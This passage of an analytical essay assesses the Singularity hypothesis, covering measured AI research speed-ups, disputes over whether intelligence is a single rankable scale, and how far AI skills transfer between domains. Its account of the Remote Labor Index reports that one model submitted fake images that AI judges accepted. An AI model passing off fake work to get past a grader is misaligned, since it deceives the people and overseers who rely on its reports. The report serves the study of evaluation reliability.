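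But the final scores, regardless of how much computing a model used, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. The two results are compatible because an expert's score flattens out towards the end of a run. Suppose an expert reaches 95 percent of their final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model that gets the full score in 20 hours counts as twice as efficient, although it is only about 5 percent ahead at that point. Models are getting much faster at reaching results that experts would have reached anyway, while their lead in quality grows slowly.

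The problems were also easy to check and gave quick feedback. Because the researchers chose them in advance, the test did not measure the ability to decide which problems are worth solving, which may be the more important part of research judgment.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day to its shared software as they did from 2021 to 2024. This does not mean that research sped up eightfold, since researchers also think, read, plan and wait for results.

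Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what it does mean. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI has not helped with the other half, a standard economic formula gives:

productivity gain = (increase in code)^(share of time spent on code) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. The gain is 2.75 if code and other work substitute poorly for each other and 2.9 if they substitute well, so the result depends little on this assumption. If extra code were useless without a matching increase in other work, researchers would at most have doubled their output of code, however fast AI wrote it, because the other work already took half of their time. An eightfold increase rules that case out, as long as researchers divide their time sensibly.

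They may not. Kwa lists tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, such as a program that diagrams a project's dependencies, and acknowledges that people may write more code because it has become more fun. AI also writes longer code. In an earlier METR trial, developers who could use AI added about 1.8 times as many lines for the same kind of task, although that estimate is shaky. Correcting for the longer code lowers the gain to a factor of around 2. Kwa's own best guess is 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree. A reader who commented on Kwa's post described a different problem, which was that his team could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often as it used to.

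Outside estimates tend to be lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, written in early 2026, puts the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times. OpenAI's staff survey implies a similar number. It asked 101 people in the company's research organization what they would give up for three months to keep their AI agents, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team. By that estimate, six people with agents do as much as ten without, so each is about 1.7 times as productive.

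When researchers become more productive, the laboratory's overall research speeds up by a smaller factor, because research also needs chips. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of research is proportional to staff productivity raised to the power of 0.55. Under this rule, making each researcher 2.8 times as productive makes research about 1.8 times as fast overall, and doubling the overall pace requires making each researcher 3.5 times as productive.

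The highest figures come from asking people how much AI helps them. In informal polls on the company's internal Slack, Anthropic's staff put their gain with its most capable internal model at about 12-fold on average, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that an earlier claim of a fourfold gain implies that Anthropic would be equally well off without AI if its technical staff could fit four hours of work, including meetings, into each hour. By Greenblatt's rule, a 12-fold gain would make research about four times as fast, which is above even METR's upper figure of 3. The same rule implies that if AI accounts for 80 percent of Anthropic's 1.9-fold acceleration, its researchers are about 2.7 times as productive, which is close to Kwa's estimate.

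People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's 2025 trial, which Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* summarizes, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. They believed AI had saved them 20 percent of their time, but it had made them 19 percent slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown no longer applies, but the gap between belief and measurement is a reason to distrust surveys on this question.

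Surveys can also mislead in the other direction. In early 2026 Anthropic used one to support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In May METR replied that the survey provided little evidence either way. It criticized the small sample, the coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model.

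### Anthropic's threshold

These disputes matter to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at roughly the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. In April 2026 the company wrote that it was "well short of" a sustained doubling.

By August it was less sure. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's public risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, but one below a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote, in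 a comment quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that on her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic had already crossed it.

On November 10, in a securities filing ahead of its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The policy applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it, and Anthropic relied on its forecasts for future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR's central figures are compatible with this. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a 1.9-fold acceleration, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is less than a doubling, though the uncertainty is wide enough to include one.

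In early December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have contributed most to the growth of AI abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than outsiders had assumed. In Tadepalli's simulations the rate of efficiency progress mattered most, so this favours those who expect an explosion from software alone. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so the better algorithms may have depended on a growing supply of chips for experiments.

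### What the measurements imply about r

Anthropic's threshold is lower than the one in the Singularity hypothesis, which requires AI to drive most of the progress. METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how near that is. Call the old pace 1. If AI supplies 80 percent of everything above it, AI's share of the total is:

| Current pace (old pace = 1) | Share of progress due to AI |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 18% |
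| 1.9 | 38% |
| 3 | 53% |

On the central figure, AI contributes somewhat more than a third. Its share would pass half, which Bostrom calls the crossover, at a pace of about 2.7, which is within METR's range. The estimate treats human and AI contributions as separate, which overstates both, because an agent's work is worth little without a person's good idea, and that idea may go untested without the agent. The estimate also leaves out whatever help AI was already giving before October 2025.

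Progress speeds up by itself only if r is above 1, and a faster pace is not evidence of that. Suppose a company's cumulative research effort doubles every year, and AI then gives its staff a single, permanent doubling in productivity. The pace of progress doubles immediately, then falls to 1.33 times the old pace after one year and 1.14 times after two, because the extra effort becomes a smaller part of the growing total. These numbers are the same for every value of r, because r multiplies the pace equally before and after the change. A doubling of the pace observed over one year could therefore be the start of an explosion or a temporary increase.

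Better tests exist in principle. If the pace kept rising while the number of chips and people stayed the same, r would have to be above 1, but no company is going to hold its spending constant to run that test. A second-best test would compare how fast algorithms improved each year with how much human and AI effort went into them. Anthropic has this kind of data, and METR saw much of it, but the published report leaves out most of what mattered.

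METR found no sign that algorithms, chips or data would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, but it changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during those 11 weeks and has little confidence in the finding. Anthropic's progress has sped up, probably mostly because of AI, but the evidence published so far fits an r of 0.8 as well as an r of 1.4.

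## Is intelligence a single quantity that can be ranked?

The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI concern programming and research, but the second claim of the Singularity hypothesis covers every ability. People often picture AI starting below humans, drawing level and ending up far above them. This requires a single scale that can rank both people and machines, and several critics deny that one exists.

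### The linear model

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call this picture the linear model, in which all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent. A chess program sits below us even though it plays better chess, because it can do little else. AGI sits level with us, and superintelligence sits above. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes AI as moving along such a line from far below the human baseline to parity with it, then to the combined intellect of humanity, and finally far beyond that.

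The linear model places intelligences in order along a line, and AI could move up that line quickly or slowly. The usual idea of an intelligence explosion relies on this model, because a curve of exponential growth would have intelligence on one axis and time on the other. If intelligences have no order, intelligence can't be what grows exponentially.

In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Vincent Müller makes a similar complaint in mathematical terms, writing that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to assume that intelligence has one dimension and that the set of intelligent agents is "well-ordered". For any finite group of agents, this means that all of them can be ranked from least to most intelligent, with ties allowed. Müller adds that neither writer discusses intelligence at any length.

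The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017) that intelligence does not have a single dimension. If it did, we should be able to rank animals as different as a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla, and nobody can. A squirrel remembers where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than a person at most other things. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

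Some minds are easy to rank against each other, even if we can't rank them all. Hutter notes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, even if we can't say exactly why. The Singularity hypothesis needs only one comparison, between a future AI and us. Kelly's animal examples show that such comparisons may have no answer, but not that they never have one.

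### What counts as human level?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that "human-level" intelligence is a shifting, vague and anthropocentric standard. It shifts because people revise it whenever a machine meets it. Mastery of chess seemed a high point of human intellect until computers achieved it. The AI pioneer John McCarthy reputedly said that as soon as something works, no one calls it AI any more.

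Advocates can deal with this by fixing the date of the human benchmark. *From AGI to ASI* sets AGI at roughly the median performance of people today, and it compares superintelligence with teams of experts who have only 2010 technology. The paper limits their technology because people could otherwise always match a superintelligence by building one and asking it for help.

The complaint about anthropocentrism is that the standard favours whatever our species is good at. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they can't spell, but nobody uses them as the benchmark. Humans learn languages easily but have a tiny working memory, read slowly and forget most of what they learn. This bias would be a serious problem for a general theory of minds, but it matters less here because the hypothesis is about what happens to humans when something surpasses them.

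The vagueness is harder to fix. To give a mind an overall score, someone has to divide thinking into kinds of task, decide how much each kind matters, and add up the results. Suppose there are only three abilities, each scored out of ten. A person scores (5, 5, 5) and a machine, X, scores (9, 9, 2). If all three count equally, X averages 6.7 and beats the person's 5. If the weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, X gets 4.8 and loses. X ranks below the person whenever the third ability has more than four-sevenths of the total weight, and no fact about X or the person determines how much weight it should have.

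Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they argue that there is no correct way to list and weigh all the possible goals and environments. A language model fails in a desert without a power supply, and people fail in the deep sea and in interstellar space. It is also unclear whether seeing objects in a cluttered room belongs in the same measure as solving verbal puzzles. For any scoring system, someone can build another that is about as plausible and gives a machine a very different score.

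### Strange intelligence and savants

Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose calling an intelligence "familiar" if it resembles ours and "strange" if it doesn't. It can resemble ours in what it can do or in how it does it. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses, and AI is the strangest intelligence we have met. It combines superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within a single field.

Their main example comes from programs that label pictures. Researchers can change an image so slightly that people notice nothing, yet the program gives it an absurd label. Critics took this as proof that the programs understand nothing, but experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 showed that they respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes to optical illusions, which fool us without proving that we lack intelligence.

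In people, skill at IQ puzzles goes along with other abilities, but it need not in a machine. Enthusiasts therefore can't infer broad ability from an AI's high IQ score, and sceptics can't dismiss an AI because it fails a task that any child could do.

The philosopher Susan Schneider reached a similar view from a concern about safety. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), she argues that language models are "savant systems", which far exceed people in some respects and fall well short in others. They can write ten pages in seconds and draw on much of the internet, but they also invent facts and tend to agree with whatever the user believes. She distinguishes them from "strict AGI", AI that matches the abilities of a normal human. A savant system would have to get worse at some things to qualify, which nobody has a reason to make happen.

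Schneider thinks a savant system could become superintelligent without ever resembling us, so superintelligence could arrive without a humanlike AI appearing first as a warning. Her view challenges the usual account of how superintelligence would develop, but not the second claim of the hypothesis, because she defines superintelligence as outsmarting humans in every way and regards it as possible. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are more doubtful. They expect people to keep an advantage in some areas for as long as machines have a different architecture from ours. This prediction about what engineers will achieve could be wrong even if there is no single scale of intelligence.

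### The general factor in people

The best-known reply to the critics is that mental abilities are correlated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single factor, which he called g, to explain this. If the correlations are strong, the choice of weights matters less, because most reasonable weightings would rank people in much the same way.

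*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarizes the evidence for g, a general factor of intelligence in humans. g typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in people's scores across a set of tests. Test sets that different psychologists built independently give versions of g that correlate above 0.95 with each other. g also predicts health, school results and performance at work.

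If all the tests in a set correlate equally with each other, the share of variance that the main factor explains is:

share = (1 + (K − 1) · c) / K

Here K is the number of tests and c is the correlation between any two of them. With five unrelated tests, the share is 20 percent, which is the baseline for comparison. With c = 0.5, the share is 60 percent for five tests, 55 percent for ten and about 51 percent for forty. Larger test sets therefore give slightly lower shares at the same correlation.

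A general factor in the scores does not prove the mind has a general ability. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, argued that scores could correlate just because each test draws on many small abilities and any two tests share some of them. Other psychologists think separate abilities help each other develop during childhood. On these accounts, g is a useful summary, like an average, and doesn't cause anything.

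The psychologist Steven Pinker defends g as a measure of differences between people but thinks it is irrelevant to AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published Pinker's argument, with a reply, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022). Pinker compares g to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines often have better sound systems too, but this correlation doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody would design a "supercar" by extrapolating the rating. He adds that if superintelligence meant a very high IQ score, it would have existed since the 1970s, when simple programs could already recall strings of digits far better than any person.

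Pinker is right that a correlation among humans need not hold for machines. But it might, and researchers can check this directly.

### One factor in AI test scores

To check whether intelligence is a single quantity, researchers treat AI models as test takers and benchmarks as the tests. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Ilić and Gignac found a single strong factor in 2024. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) also found one. Krakauer also ran his own analysis.

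| Analysis | Data | Variance explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | about 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation* | A large dataset of model answers | almost 70% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |

All of these shares are at least as high as the typical range for people, but some studies find more than one factor. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three, labelled language modelling, comprehension and reasoning, although comprehension correlated with both others. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to samples of tests and models that are not varied enough. *Cost-Efficient Estimation* also found that up to three factors were larger than chance would produce, and *Improving LLM Leaderboards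 with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a general factor and smaller links between tests of similar content.

Part of the general factor among AI models reflects improvement over time, because recent models beat old ones at almost everything. Similarly, shoe size and spelling correlate strongly among children aged five to fifteen because older children have bigger feet and spell better. When Krakauer removed the steady trend over time from the AI scores, the share of variance the factor explains fell from 90 to 77 percent. The factor therefore remains large, and models that are unusually good for their date at one thing tend to be unusually good at others.

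Krakauer also split the models by period, using four benchmarks. The first factor's share of the variance was 92 percent for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent for the following six months, and 64 percent from September 2024, when models that reason step by step appeared. He sees this as a sign that AI abilities are spreading out instead of merging into one. The evidence is thin because the last group has only four models, and four models taking four tests would give a first-factor share of roughly 60 percent even if the scores were random. Krakauer also warns that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

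Another of his findings is weaker evidence than it looks. After he subtracted the general factor, most of the leftover scores correlated negatively, at −0.24 on average, as if skill at one test came with weakness at another. But when the five tests contribute almost equally to the factor, as they did here, subtracting it forces the average to about −0.25, regardless of the models' abilities. Two pairs of tests stayed positively correlated, which is better evidence of separate abilities. One pair was hard mathematics and science questions, and the other was simple arithmetic and programming.

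Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same and show a general factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs everything, so improving it improves the model at every task. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each one separately because customers want all of them.

Epoch AI sees a hint that a model's mix of abilities depends on what its developer chooses to work on. The evidence is a weak second factor, separate from general ability, that distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models. They were better than their general level would predict at carrying out tasks on a computer, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits what Anthropic had chosen to work on. However, the factor was only borderline significant and concerns models from 2024 and 2025.

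Even a perfect general factor among models would not put people and models on the same scale. Suppose three people score (2, 1), (4, 2) and (6, 3) on puzzles and factual knowledge, while three models score (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). Within each group, one factor explains all the differences. Yet the person with (4, 2) and the model with (2, 4) cannot be ranked, because the person scores higher on puzzles and the model scores higher on factual knowledge. Similarly, in practice, most people find the abstract visual puzzles in some AI tests easy and do little better than guessing on postgraduate science questions, while many language models have had the opposite results.

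### A formula that ranks everything

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without reference to humans. Their measure is the average success of an agent across every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more:

intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−L) · V

V is the agent's expected success in an environment, from 0 to 1. L is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another counts about a thousandth as much. Every agent gets a score between 0 and 1, so any two agents can be ranked. In theory, one agent has the highest possible score, though no computer could run it. Hutter calls the definition objective and unbiased.

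The measure proves that a complete ranking of minds is possible, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't deny. They object that any such ranking depends on a choice, and this one depends on the choice of programming language, which affects program length. Suppose agent A succeeds 90 percent of the time in one environment and 10 percent in another, while agent B succeeds 50 and 90 percent of the time. If the shortest programs for the two environments take 2 and 5 bits, A scores 0.23 and B scores 0.15. In a language where they take 5 and 2 bits, A scores 0.05 and B scores 0.24.

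Defenders can answer that program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. It is also unclear why simple environments should count for more if the aim is to compare minds that live in a complicated one.

*From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Legg and Hutter, uses the measure only as loose support for the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum. It suggests that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the measure to tasks of present and future human interest. This would make the score more relevant, but the score would then depend on human preferences about which tasks to include.

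### Superiority without a scale

The hypothesis can claim that AI will be superior without using any of these scales. If a machine, Y, scores (6, 6, 6), its weighted average is 6 for any weights that add up to one, compared with 5 for the person who scores (5, 5, 5). Y dominates the person, meaning that it is better on every dimension.

Dominance avoids the arbitrary choice of weights. If Y is better at everything, no weighting can favour the person, but if Y is worse at even one thing, putting enough weight on it reverses the result. Dominance also doesn't depend on the scale used to mark each test, since stretching or squeezing the marks for one ability doesn't change the order on that ability.

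An average can even rank the wrong machine higher. With equal weights, X, which scores (9, 9, 2), averages 6.7 and Y averages 6, but only Y is superior to the person in every domain, as the second claim requires.

In his reply to Pinker, Aaronson concedes that he can't give necessary and sufficient conditions for superintelligence. But he says we can think of airplanes and smartphones as mere tools only because we can still do so many tasks that they can't, and he asks what will happen when machines can do everything important much better than we can. Pinker answers that "everything" covers a long list of separate and difficult problems, and that nobody has much reason to build one machine that solves them all. He is disputing how likely such dominance is, not what it means.

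A lead of 6 to 5 is hardly *vast* superiority. One can measure the size of a lead by the number of people and the amount of time needed to match the machine. *From AGI to ASI* describes a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and that does the work perhaps ten times as fast. An advocate can apply this test separately to medicine, engineering and military strategy without adding the results together.

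Some arbitrariness remains, because someone has to choose the domains and decide how finely to divide them. No machine will be better than every human at everything if the list includes things like being a particular child's mother, so Bostrom's definition covers only "virtually all domains of interest". An AI might also drive more safely than people on average but worse in snow, in which case it would dominate if "driving" were one domain but not if "driving in snow" were a separate one. Finer divisions make dominance harder to achieve but more convincing, because an AI that is better on the finest division is also better on any coarser one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect gaps to remain, but whether they do depends on what machines can do, not on the concept of intelligence.

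### Growth does need a scale

Dominance can show who is more intelligent, but not how fast anyone's intelligence is growing. Claims that intelligence is growing exponentially, or that it doubled last year, require a scale with a true zero on which equal steps mean equal gains. Temperature in degrees Celsius has equal steps but no true zero, so 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C. Test scores usually have neither property. As the forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* puts it, someone who gets six out of ten in a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but not 50 percent better.

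The same applies to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index assumes that scores on every benchmark follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises, and this assumption determines how much ability a given rise in score represents. On any one benchmark, going from 50 to 73 percent counts as the same gain in ability as going from 88 to 95. Other curves fit the data about as well and would give different gains. The order of the models would hardly change, but claims about how fast they are improving could.

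The length of tasks that AI can complete does have a true zero and equal steps, because it is measured in time. But according to the forum post, if ability grew in proportion to task length, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined.

A change of scale can turn a finite measure into an infinite one. As an AI's share of correct answers approaches 100%, for example, the average time between its mistakes approaches infinity. Hutter makes the same point about chess scores that approach perfect play. He thinks the finite scale is more natural, but adds that a tiny lead on it might still decide which of two competing agents survives.

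Chalmers's argument based on particular capacities and the recent models that track software efficiency do not require a scale of intelligence, but they do not establish how much AI's other abilities would improve.

Advocates could instead measure the speed of progress by recording how long AI takes in each domain to go from matching an average professional to beating the best human teams. If this took twenty years in the first domains that AI mastered, two years in later ones and two months after that, people could reasonably call it an explosion without putting a number on intelligence.

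## Can AI become superior in every domain at once?

Whether AI would overtake people in one domain after another depends on how far gains in AI research carry over to medicine, business, politics and war. Chalmers called this a substantive question and left it open. Many forecasters assume the gains carry over easily. In the scenario *AI 2027*, full automation of coding leads within a year to systems "vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task".

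Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, thinks this is a mistake. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Reed expects that an AI improving itself in an isolated laboratory would keep raising its test scores without becoming much more capable outside. He argues in five steps:

1. Almost every skill takes practice to acquire.
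2. For most skills, AI companies have no data that would let a model practise.
3. Learning from fewer examples does not help where the data does not exist at all.
4. Simulations cannot supply the missing data.
5. In most fields other than coding, the data will therefore come only from using AI throughout the economy.

Reed doesn't rule out superintelligence, and he expects the world to look nothing like normal in fifty years. He denies only that superintelligence would come quickly from a data centre cut off from everything else. The second claim of the Singularity hypothesis sets no date, so it could be true even if Reed is right, provided that companies put AI to work in one industry after another and AI surpassed humans in each.

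### Does every skill need practice?

Reed observes that AI can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam while being far from able to work as a lawyer, and can still lose at noughts and crosses. He attributes this to which tasks the models have practised. Companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in an artificial environment and receives a reward for success. Mechanize, a company that builds these environments, says that for each one an engineer spends a week on a single failure seen in a leading model. If skills transferred freely between domains, companies would not need to fix failures one at a time.

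This may only show that the work is slow when people do it. Fixing 10,000 failures at a week each would take one engineer about 190 years, but thousands of automated engineers could do it in weeks. They would still have to know what counts as success in each task, which is the subject of Reed's fourth step.

A reader of the essay suggested that AI skills might suddenly transfer between fields. In grokking, a neural network that has only memorised its training examples abruptly starts to solve new ones. Nobody knows whether something similar could happen across whole fields of work, or how much training it would take. The general factor in AI test scores doesn't settle the question, because it would also appear if developers simply trained their models on everything customers wanted.

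### Work that leaves no record

Language models are trained on an enormous amount of text about most jobs, but Reed argues that most of it is description, commentary or advice, not a record of the steps of doing the job. He compares learning from such text to training the chess program AlphaZero on commentary instead of games. His own example is the card game Dominion, where Claude's training taught it to write compelling strategy advice but was a poor way to produce a player that wins. Coding is the major exception because the text is the work itself, and programmers share their code on GitHub. No such archive exists for raising money from investors, winning a knife fight or negotiating with a militia.

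The Remote Labor Index is a good test of this step because it covers many kinds of paid work. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI gave AI agents 240 real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, which had taken people an average of 29 hours each, and specialists judged whether a client would accept the results. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report, the best model completed 2.5 percent of the jobs in October 2025 and 41.3 percent in November 2026. The agents did best at audio, images, reports and gathering data. They struggled with jobs where many files have to fit together, such as house plans, and often with programming.

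Neither the trouble with programming nor the speed of the gains outside it fits Reed's account well. But all these jobs end in a finished file, so they leave a better record than most work. The index excludes manual work, conversations with clients and projects that last for months, where Reed expects the least data.

Models did worse on GDPx, a test in which the research firm SemiAnalysis gave them long assignments in eleven fields, including a mock private equity deal with about 2,000 files to search. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model passed 12 percent overall and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Lawyers produce vast amounts of text, so the low scores in law support Reed's distinction between text about a job and a record of doing it.

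Scores also depend on how the work is marked, however. GDPx counts only passes, whereas *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave partial credit on tasks that Epoch AI staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two leading models scored 65 percent on average. A model can do most of a job well without finishing anything an employer would accept.

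### Learning from few examples

AI companies could make up for scarce data if their models learned more from each example. Reed doubts that models have improved much at this, and adds that even a thousandfold improvement wouldn't help where there is no relevant data. That is true, but few fields have no data at all. A model that learned more from each example could also collect its own data once it started work.

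Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People could solve all the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1 percent. Six months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test. On 96 percent of the levels the model needed fewer actions than the median person who had completed them, and on average it needed about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead in the number of actions needed.

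Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra's top score depended on special software that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. When Astra could carry forward only its own notes, it scored 62.7 percent. The higher score seems the fairer comparison, since human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago.

This is the best evidence against Reed's first step, since a player cannot practise a game it has never seen. The 99.9 percent run was expensive, at about $19,000 in computing, but an isolated laboratory has plenty of computing. Reed argues that such a laboratory lacks experience of the world, but Astra needed very little experience of each game.

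ARC Prize does not consider the result proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. It also publishes some of the games, so a developer could have practised on similar ones. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of AI companies, called the model impressive but said the key question was how robust its ability was. He expected it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real tasks and to do best where answers can be verified.

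Reed also considers continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job. A system might leave the laboratory knowing little about business or war but learn so quickly that it soon excelled at both. Reed doubts that a laboratory could develop such a system without varied real problems to test it on. ARC-AGI-3 weakens this objection, since its designers created varied artificial problems that turned out to be a useful test of quick learning.

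But games give immediate feedback, unlike much of the world. Suppose a new treatment takes a year to show whether it works, and each attempt builds on the last. A learner that needs five attempts instead of fifty finishes in five years instead of fifty. It would be far ahead of human researchers, but not within weeks of leaving a data centre. Many copies of an AI could learn side by side and pool what they found, but this would save time only where the attempts don't depend on each other.

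### Can a laboratory simulate the rest?

Reed doubts simulation partly because a laboratory can't tell whether a model has improved at something the laboratory can't observe. He imagines a future Claude trying to judge from a "Become-POTUS eval" whether its successor is better at winning the American presidency.

The Remote Labor Index offers some evidence on this point. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing human judges with AI judges calibrated on older models. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the experiment, says the AI judges overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8 about 2.5-fold. In one 3D-modelling job, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images, which someone could have noticed only by opening the model file.

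The AI judges ranked the models in roughly the right order, which is all a laboratory needs to tell which of two models is better. Training requires more reliable judges than a one-off comparison does, because it rewards whatever they approve. A model whose fake images passed the judges would learn to produce more of them, and in time the ranking could become wrong too.

Reed's other reason, which he calls more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Reed argues that information about what people want comes into existence when they buy, refuse and bargain, so even a perfect simulator couldn't contain it beforehand. As an analogy, he describes preparing for Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning every round, and the plans are worthless within five minutes of play.

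This shows that an isolated AI could not know everything about a market, but not that people would know more. Human entrepreneurs and negotiators can't see other people's future choices either, and an AI only has to predict those choices better than they do. People have the advantage of years of practice with customers and rivals, so the argument depends on how well a model can learn from existing records.

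Simulation works very well where the rules are known. AlphaZero, for example, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself. *From AGI to ASI* mentions simulators of whole social systems, populated by AI agents, but it is unclear whether they are realistic enough for an AI to learn to run a company.

The laboratory in Reed's argument is also more isolated than any real one. AI companies have huge numbers of users, and they are building agents that operate ordinary computer programs. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this ability, and took about 40 minutes per task, while an earlier model scored 65.7 percent and took 75 minutes. Reed names computer use as one way to give models practice at work that text doesn't capture. He also thinks AI companies might take over industries one at a time and collect the data themselves, or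 build factories and have the workers wear cameras. This would limit progress to the speed of business, which is still fast compared with most economic changes in history.

### Fields where answers are cheap to check

AI succeeded in very different subjects in 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) mentions computer-checked work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and on the generalized Riemann hypothesis, both among the most famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a hacking test. In July, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that halved the effective key strength of HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures. In October,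 the keeper of an online list of unsolved historical ciphers told Agence France-Presse that AI had helped people crack most of them since mid-September.

In all of these fields a wrong answer is easy to recognise. A proof checker rejects a faulty proof, a failed hack doesn't gain access, cryptographers can work through an attack on paper, and the wrong key to a cipher produces gibberish. This fits Marcus's expectation and Reed's account, because easy checking lets a laboratory give its models unlimited practice.

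In biology, checking a discovery can take much longer than making it. In September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. In early October the system's function was still unknown, and determining it requires laboratory experiments. CNN reported a dispute over whether researchers in Copenhagen had made the discovery first.

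The ciphers are probably an example of the transfer between domains that Reed finds little evidence for. General-purpose models solved them, and it seems unlikely that any company had trained its models specifically on coded letters from past centuries. The models probably combined knowledge of languages, history and programming. DeepMind's earlier successes at Go and protein folding each required a separate program.

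### Jagged abilities

A system has jagged abilities if it is superhuman at some tasks and below human level at others. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment with management consultants as the most direct evidence of this. AI substantially improved their work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. A jagged system can be very good on average but hard to use, because people can't easily see where it will fail.

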